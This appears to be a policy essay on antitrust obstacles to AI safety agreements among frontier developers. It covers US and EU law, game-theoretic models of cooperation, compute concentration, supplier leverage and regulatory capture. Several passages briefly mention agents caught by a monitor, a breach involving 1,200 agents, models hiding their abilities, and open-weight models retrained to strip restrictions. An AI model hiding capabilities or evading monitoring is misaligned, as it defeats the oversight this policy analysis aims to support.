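|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | One plan, as the companies describe it | Later changes to the plan | Private plaintiffs and states |
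| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Agreements to limit output | Anyone, but usually for single damages |
| Policy statement like that of 2014 | Technical warnings and defences | Release dates and the pace of development | Private plaintiffs and states |
| Proposed statutory exemption | Warnings and agreed delays that address listed dangers | Cooperation for other purposes | Anyone who claims the companies went beyond it |

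Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan and issue a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department can move quickly. In July 2020 it used an emergency procedure that promised answers within seven days to clear a plan by Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for Covid-19. The companies had agreed not to exchange prices.

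A letter like this would suit the biological-weapons promise, because the companies could specify the test, the tester and the maximum delay. Woodward's offer of a meeting gives them an easy way to begin. But such a letter would state only what the department intends at the time, and Adam Candeub, Trump's nominee to head the Antitrust Division, might see the matter differently. It also wouldn't have stopped the subscribers from suing.

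The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures case by case, and limits damages to the actual harm if the companies have notified the government. In the example above, a 10% chance of paying 10 instead of 30 adds only 1 to the cost of complying, bringing the total to 4. That is less than the law would cost, so the coalition survives. The Act could cover research into better tests, but as Felstead notes, it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger and are open to review.

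Since 2004 the Act has also protected organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. A standards body controlled by three developers might not meet those conditions, so its founders have a reason to share power with outsiders.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A similar statement on AI could cover jailbreaks, incidents and test methods. It wouldn't bind judges, but they might find it persuasive. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of everything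 in the table of risks except a common slowdown and a joint refusal to supply.

Only Congress can reliably protect an agreed slowdown from competition law. On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies share information about AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI solely to reduce those risks, provided they first notify the Justice Department in writing. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and omits agreed delays from its list of key provisions, but the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) mentions them plainly. Google supports the bill, as do several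 AI safety groups and experts at conservative think tanks.

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), offered in the House in June, is similar but gives more detail on how an exemption might work. It covers cooperation on AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, loss of control over a model, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to these dangers. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. The Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission could ask a court to stop the cooperation, and the companies would lose their protection if officials determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition.

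This design gives officials early notice of a pause and lets them intervene, but doesn't require their prior approval. The public would learn little, because Latta's text exempts the notices from disclosure. The companies' protection would also depend on who is in office, since a new administration might consider conduct unreasonable even if the last one had accepted it.

An antitrust exemption could also make agreements between developers enforceable. Courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, so at present a developer that breaks a pacing contract could use antitrust law as its defence. With an exemption, developers could probably write compensation for a breach into the contract and sue for it, which would supply the immediate penalty that the Forum's rules lack. They might still be unable to punish a violator by jointly refusing to deal with it, because the bill's sponsors say that it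 prohibits boycotts. The exemption also wouldn't require any company to make an agreement.

AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records no Senate action on the bill after its introduction. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it or attaches it to another one, possibly the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The older law that exempts the sharing of cyber threat information runs only until 11 December 2026, though the House has voted to extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

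A law requiring every developer to pause at a given danger level would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### European law

An American exemption wouldn't protect developers from Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in the context of pricing software, that the European Commission doesn't have to prove a formal agreement if companies coordinated in other ways or exchanged sensitive information. But Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition.

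In 1999 the Commission used this exception to allow an agreement by the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to stop making their least energy-efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. Developers that agreed to withhold models until they passed a biological-weapons test could cite the washing-machine decision, provided that each company remained free to test more strictly than the others.

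## How concentration of compute and capability changes the prospects

Six companies can watch each other more easily than sixty can, so the market concentration that worries competition officials could help a safety promise last. For that to happen, the leading companies would need to be fairly equal, discover breaches quickly and stay well ahead of everyone else.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

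The research institute Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25% and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

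The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. If each was as powerful as an H100, 100,000 of them would add about a tenth to China's stock but equal only half a percent of the world's total.

Frontier developers often build their models with chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025.

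| Developer | Computing power, in H100-equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps a little under 2 million | Google |
| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps 1 million | Mostly Meta |

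Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's working AI computing power, but their share may be growing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% between them. If the two started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing so fast.

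Nvidia's chips power the vast majority of AI systems, according to CNA. But Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide nearly a fifth of the world's computing power, so Nvidia's share can't be much above four-fifths.

Capability is less concentrated than computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had the strongest model by some common measure since 2023. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi wrote that new models from Google and Meta in the autumn of 2026 might complicate an agreed slowdown.

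Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Both estimates predate the strongest models of late 2026, and benchmark scores can hide weaknesses. But in May 2026 Epoch AI still described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier with roughly a twentieth of the world's chips, probably helped by published research and efficient methods. A government that judged the leaders' advantage by their share of chips would overestimate how much time a promise among them could provide.

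### How many companies can keep a promise

Suppose n equal companies share a profit of 1 in every period for as long as they all keep a promise. A company that breaks the promise takes the whole profit for L periods, until the others find out. Cooperation then ends for good and the company earns nothing more. With the same discount factor δ as before, keeping the promise is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) today and breaking it is worth (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). The promise holds if

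δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which each company would keep its word.

| Number of equal companies | Breach found after 1 period | Breach found after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A smaller group is easier to hold together because each member has a larger share to lose and less to gain by taking the rest. But quick detection matters more here. If six companies need four periods to detect a breach, halving their number lowers the required discount factor from 0.96 to 0.90, while keeping all six and detecting the breach after one period lowers it to 0.83. With a discount factor of 0.9, up to ten companies can keep the promise if detection takes one period, but only two can if it takes four.

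Having fewer companies also reduces the risk that one of them is reckless. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one company badly underestimated the danger was 47% with six companies, and it would be 27% with three.

The calculation exaggerates both the temptation to release a model early and the punishment for doing so. A company that released early would not win every customer. If it took only half of the total profit, six companies would need a discount factor of 0.67 to sustain cooperation when detection takes one period. But the company would also keep some business after cooperation ended. If three companies could each still earn half their former share, the required discount factor would rise from 0.67 to 0.80.

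Real companies also have unequal shares. With a discount factor of 0.9 and detection after one period, a company keeps its promise only if it gets at least 10% of the profit. Suppose three companies split a profit of 100 per period into 60, 35 and 5. The smallest company's 5 per period is worth 50 today, while a breach would bring it 100 at once, so it breaks the promise. A market with one giant and several small rivals may therefore be worse for self-regulation than one with six equal companies, even though it is more concentrated.

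An association could persuade a small member to stay by offering extra benefits, such as testing help or access to research. Some rivals already have a stake in each other's success. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. xAI's income from the deal depends on Anthropic's prosperity, though neither company is known to have made the deal conditional on safety.

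### When outsiders are close behind

The calculation also assumes that the members' profit lasts forever, but outsiders may catch up if the members slow down. Suppose outsiders take T periods to catch up, and the promise is worthless after that. Even a company that valued next year's money as highly as today's would then keep the promise only if T was at least n × L, the number of companies multiplied by the time needed to detect a breach.

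With a lead of seven months and a complete pause, three companies would have to detect a breach within about ten weeks, and six companies within about five. A company that cared less about the future would comply only if it expected detection even sooner. After a monitor raised the alarm, OpenAI took 23 days to realise what its agents were doing, which would be quick enough in this example. The incident in a test of Google's Gemini became public at least three months after it happened, which would be too slow even for three companies.

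How long the members' lead lasts depends on the agreement's design. If the members slow to half speed while outsiders continue at full speed, a seven-month lead lasts fourteen months, which allows twice as much time for detection as a full pause would. A thirty-day check for biological-weapons risks reduces the lead even less. It delays each model by a month, but the members keep developing at the same speed, so outsiders gain only one month in total. A short lead is therefore a serious objection to a pacing agreement but a weak one to a testing rule.

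The members could also include the outsiders in the agreement. Eight companies with no outsiders behind them could keep a promise if their discount factor were at least 0.875 and they detected breaches after one period. But inspecting Chinese developers would probably take longer than inspecting American ones, and if detection took four periods, the companies would need a discount factor of 0.97.

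The chance of a wider agreement looks small at present. In his essay, Amodei said he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The criticism is partly propaganda, but a Chinese developer would have little reason to keep a promise designed to leave it further behind.

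Open-weight developers pose a different problem, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Even if every leading company kept its biological-weapons promise, another developer might release a model with the same dangerous knowledge some months later. The promise would still be useful if governments spent those months preparing, for example by tightening checks on synthetic DNA orders, but much less so if they assumed from the leaders' good conduct that the danger had passed.

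### What suppliers can see and withhold

Only a few companies can provide chips, electricity and data centres on the scale a frontier developer needs. Each company's ability to punish a developer for breaking a promise depends on how much of the developer's activity it can see and which supplies it can withhold.

| Supplier | What it can see | What it can withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
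| Chip maker | Orders and shipments | New chips and technical support | Chips it has already sold keep working |
| Cloud company | Who the customer is, and how many chips it uses for how long | Computing power, immediately | It loses rent and may own part of the customer |
| Rival developer with spare capacity | Much the same as a cloud company | The same | It may gain from harming the customer |

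None of these suppliers could tell from its ordinary records whether a developer had tested whether a model could help with biological weapons. An evaluator would have to find the breach before the supplier could impose the penalty. Suppliers would be more useful for checking a pacing agreement, because a cloud company would notice a large training run, which needs thousands of chips for weeks.

But measuring training compute is becoming a less reliable way to limit capability. Ansari explains that a developer can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In his example, this lets a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power match a larger one. A cap on training compute would not cover these gains, so suppliers would also have to monitor how developers run their models, which would raise harder questions about customers'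 privacy.

Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, though not always in a form good enough for a regulator. He judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its built-in restrictions, and if they run it on their own computer, no cloud company can switch it off.

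### Why suppliers may refuse

Cutting off a developer is expensive for its supplier. If xAI stopped serving Anthropic for a month, it would lose up to $1.25 billion in rent. Some cloud companies would also lose on their investments. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue until 2030, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, says Microsoft's early deal gave OpenAI cheap computing power in return for commitments to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud. A deal like that gives the supplier influence over the developer but also a strong reason to want it to keep growing.

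Nvidia depends on its customers too. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. If Nvidia refused to sell to one of them, it would lose a large part of its income and encourage the others to design their own chips. Google already designs its own, and Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in computing power to those chips, so Nvidia couldn't do much to discipline Google. Epoch AI also reported that Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, which would make Anthropic less dependent on the companies that rent it computing power.

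Nvidia signed the Accord, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the warnings behind the calls to slow down. In September he said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that scaring people was irresponsible (Financial Express, *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*). Only weeks earlier, he had said that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

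Huang can hold these views and still keep the Accord, because it calls for company controls and audits but does not limit Nvidia's chip sales. He may well support measures that make AI agents safer to use. In October, Hong (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that Nvidia was stepping in to help prevent further breaches by agents. Safer agents would help sell more chips, while a pacing agreement would probably reduce demand for them, so a government should expect more help from Nvidia with agent safety than with pacing.

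The large cloud companies have not promised to act as enforcers either. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have not signed the Accord, which does not mention suppliers cutting off a member. Amazon has declined to support an industry-wide slowdown, though it says developers should release models only after rigorous testing.

Governments can require suppliers to do things they won't do voluntarily. American export controls have helped keep China's share of computing power low, but customers have adapted. After the United States tightened its rules on Nvidia's H20 chip, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, and smugglers continued to bring in advanced chips. An American developer would find a similar order harder to evade, because it couldn't easily hide data centres that use as much electricity as a city. But such an order would be a law enforced through suppliers,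 and competition law makes it risky for suppliers to organise a boycott themselves.

### Who has the knowledge to judge a model

Safety-relevant capability needs separate attention because a developer with plenty of chips may still be bad at safety. This capability includes skilled evaluators, computing power for tests, access to unreleased models, and powerful hacking tools that companies keep from the public. Only a few organisations have much of any of these.

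Concentration can produce better rules. OpenAI's engineers learned about one danger from the breach at Hugging Face. Someone who had never run 1,200 agents at once would probably not have thought to write a rule against it. Leading developers also see new capabilities in their unreleased models months before anyone else does, so they can draft a test before the public needs it.

Concentration can also give an industry association something valuable to offer its members. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let a group of organisations use Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public, to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Losing access to a tool like that would matter far more to a company than being excluded from a meeting. An association that controlled such access could set conditions for it, such as requiring members' models to pass a biological-weapons test before each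 release.

But the tool is valuable only until rivals build something as good, so the association would have to keep finding new benefits. Withdrawing a defensive tool would also put the public at risk, just as cutting off threat information would.

Governments have much less computing power than frontier developers. If a thorough safety test needed 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, it would take the equivalent of 17,000 H100s. That is about three times the capacity of Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer that opened in 2025 with 5,448 chips roughly comparable to the H100. Government testers would have to borrow the developer's machines or rent from a company that may own part of the developer.

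The planners of SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up, disagree about how to respond to this. 李 reports that some of them want to add to the tests the Commerce Department's centre already runs, but that the group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the centre. Officials would have to rely on SAFA for the results if it ran the most demanding tests, whereas they would become less dependent on the industry if SAFA paid for equipment and let government staff run the tests.

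How well a government can check AI developers' claims depends on the subject. At the White House meeting on 3 December 2026, officials and the Accord's signatories discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography. They repeated the government's assessment that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. The United States employs many of the world's best codebreakers, so it can judge such a claim itself, but it has no comparable staff for deciding whether a model is hiding its abilities.

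Smaller countries are worse off. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. Most of those countries have no frontier developer and can't train experts on models they aren't allowed to examine.

Independent evaluators are also so scarce that it is hard to find one without ties to the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, which comes to more than 60 times the Frontier Model Forum's yearly revenue.

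These ties don't prove that anyone has softened a report, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. But a company with many evaluators to choose from could choose one without a conflict of interest. Universities could train more evaluators, and governments could fund their first few years of work, though this would probably take longer than building another data centre.

### The cartel charge

Economists use the condition δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n to study price-fixing, so the circumstances that help a few companies keep a safety promise also help them exploit their customers. This lends some support to Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who called the leading American labs a "cartel". In a blog post quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express), he wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write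 the rules for such an important technology.

Gomez considers the risks real and wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). He also praised Trump for opposing calls for self-regulation. Two weeks later, Trump celebrated the Accord as "tremendous self-regulation".

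Gomez has a commercial interest too. Cohere sells models that governments and companies can run on their own machines, so a government that distrusts the American labs is a likely customer. In June he told Fortune (2026) that "renting AI from someone rather than owning it is a national security risk". Officials should be as sceptical of his advice as of Amodei's, though he may still be right about who should write the rules.

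Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, made a similar point with his remark about "moat-digging". But barriers to new competitors don't have to be deliberate, because the same rule can burden a small company far more than a large one. A $10 million yearly safety audit would cost a company with revenue of $67 billion about 0.015% of that revenue, and a company with revenue of $100 million 10%.

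Open-weight developers also could not follow a rule that required every developer to monitor how people use its model after release, or to shut the model down in an emergency. Large companies that sell access to closed models could use such a rule to remove a source of cheap competition without mentioning it.

The usual reply is that safety rules should depend on a model's capability, not its maker's size. SAFA's planners intend to use a capability threshold, so a small company that fine-tunes a modest model for hospitals would be exempt. But if an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon, the case for testing it would be stronger than for a closed model, because its developer couldn't withdraw it later. The benefits of cheap competition don't justify skipping that test. A public fund could pay for it, which would remove the burden that falls hardest on small companies.

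Cooperation can also increase competition. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that competitors who work together may cut costs, combine complementary skills and innovate faster, and that officials should ask whether an agreement restricts output or excludes rivals. A shared library of biological tests would help newcomers that couldn't afford to write their own if it were open to everyone, but it would help keep them out if only the founders could use it.

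One way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart is by who loses from them. A cartel makes its members richer at their customers' expense, whereas a genuine safety agreement usually requires its members to give something up, at least at first. Those members should also be willing to let outsiders check that the agreement does what they claim. If developers asked for an exemption from competition law but refused to publish their test results, Gomez's explanation would become more convincing.

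Scholars disagree about whether concentration is likely to last. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) found concentration in several layers of the industry, including chips and cloud services, and argued that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected the industry to become less competitive because established companies control computing power, data and distribution. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) disputes the view that the technology itself leads to a single dominant supplier. Chinese and open-weight models are only a short way behind the leading ones, which is some evidence for its position. If that paper is right, a self-regulator built around today's three or six leaders could be out of date within a few years.

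### Capture and companies too important to punish

When only a few companies understand a technology, lawmakers tend to rely on them for advice and even for draft laws. Regulators who rely on these companies for long enough may come to serve the industry, which political scientists call regulatory capture.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a recent draft federal bill that, he says, Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the bill, to stop a company from training a dangerous model, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not defer to the regulator, and each order would expire after 45 days.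 States would lose the power to halt a model or to require safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports.

Anthropic could reply that an order to stop training might cost it billions of dollars, so officials should have to prove their case. The federal government currently has no dedicated power of this kind, and the administration's improvised export controls in June gave Anthropic little protection against a mistake. But officials could meet the draft's standard of proof only with detailed knowledge of an unreleased model, and the company would have most of that knowledge. The draft would also undo state laws of the kind Anthropic has publicly supported. A government with its own testers could better tell which clauses protect against arbitrary orders and which make the power almost useless.

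Concentration also makes it harder to punish a company, because its customers may have nowhere else to go. American prosecutors learned this from the accounting industry. In 2002 they indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms large enough to audit the biggest companies, for destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm collapsed, and the Supreme Court did not overturn its conviction until 2005. That year KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted to helping clients with fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial, and many observers thought they were afraid of reducing four firms to three.

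A leading AI developer may be in a similar position. If a government suspended one of the three strongest, banks, hospitals and public agencies would have to move their work to the other two. Those companies might not have the computing power to serve them, since supply was already tight in spring 2026 and the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30%. Because investment in AI chips and data centres is near 3% of American GDP, officials might also hesitate to frighten investors. A developer that expects this hesitation will take any threat to shut it down less seriously.

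Smaller penalties avoid most of the problem. A regulator could halt one training run, delay one release or fine the company while its existing models stayed in use. Customers could prepare by making sure they can switch suppliers. A hospital, for example, could keep a capable open-weight model running on its own machines as a backup.

Encouraging more companies to become frontier developers would also make each one easier to punish, and CSET argues that a more varied industry would be more resilient in general. But a joint promise would be harder to keep. In the earlier calculation with a discount factor of 0.9, the promise would still hold if the number of companies grew from three to ten, provided they detected breaches after one period. If detection took three periods, adding a fourth company would be enough to break it.
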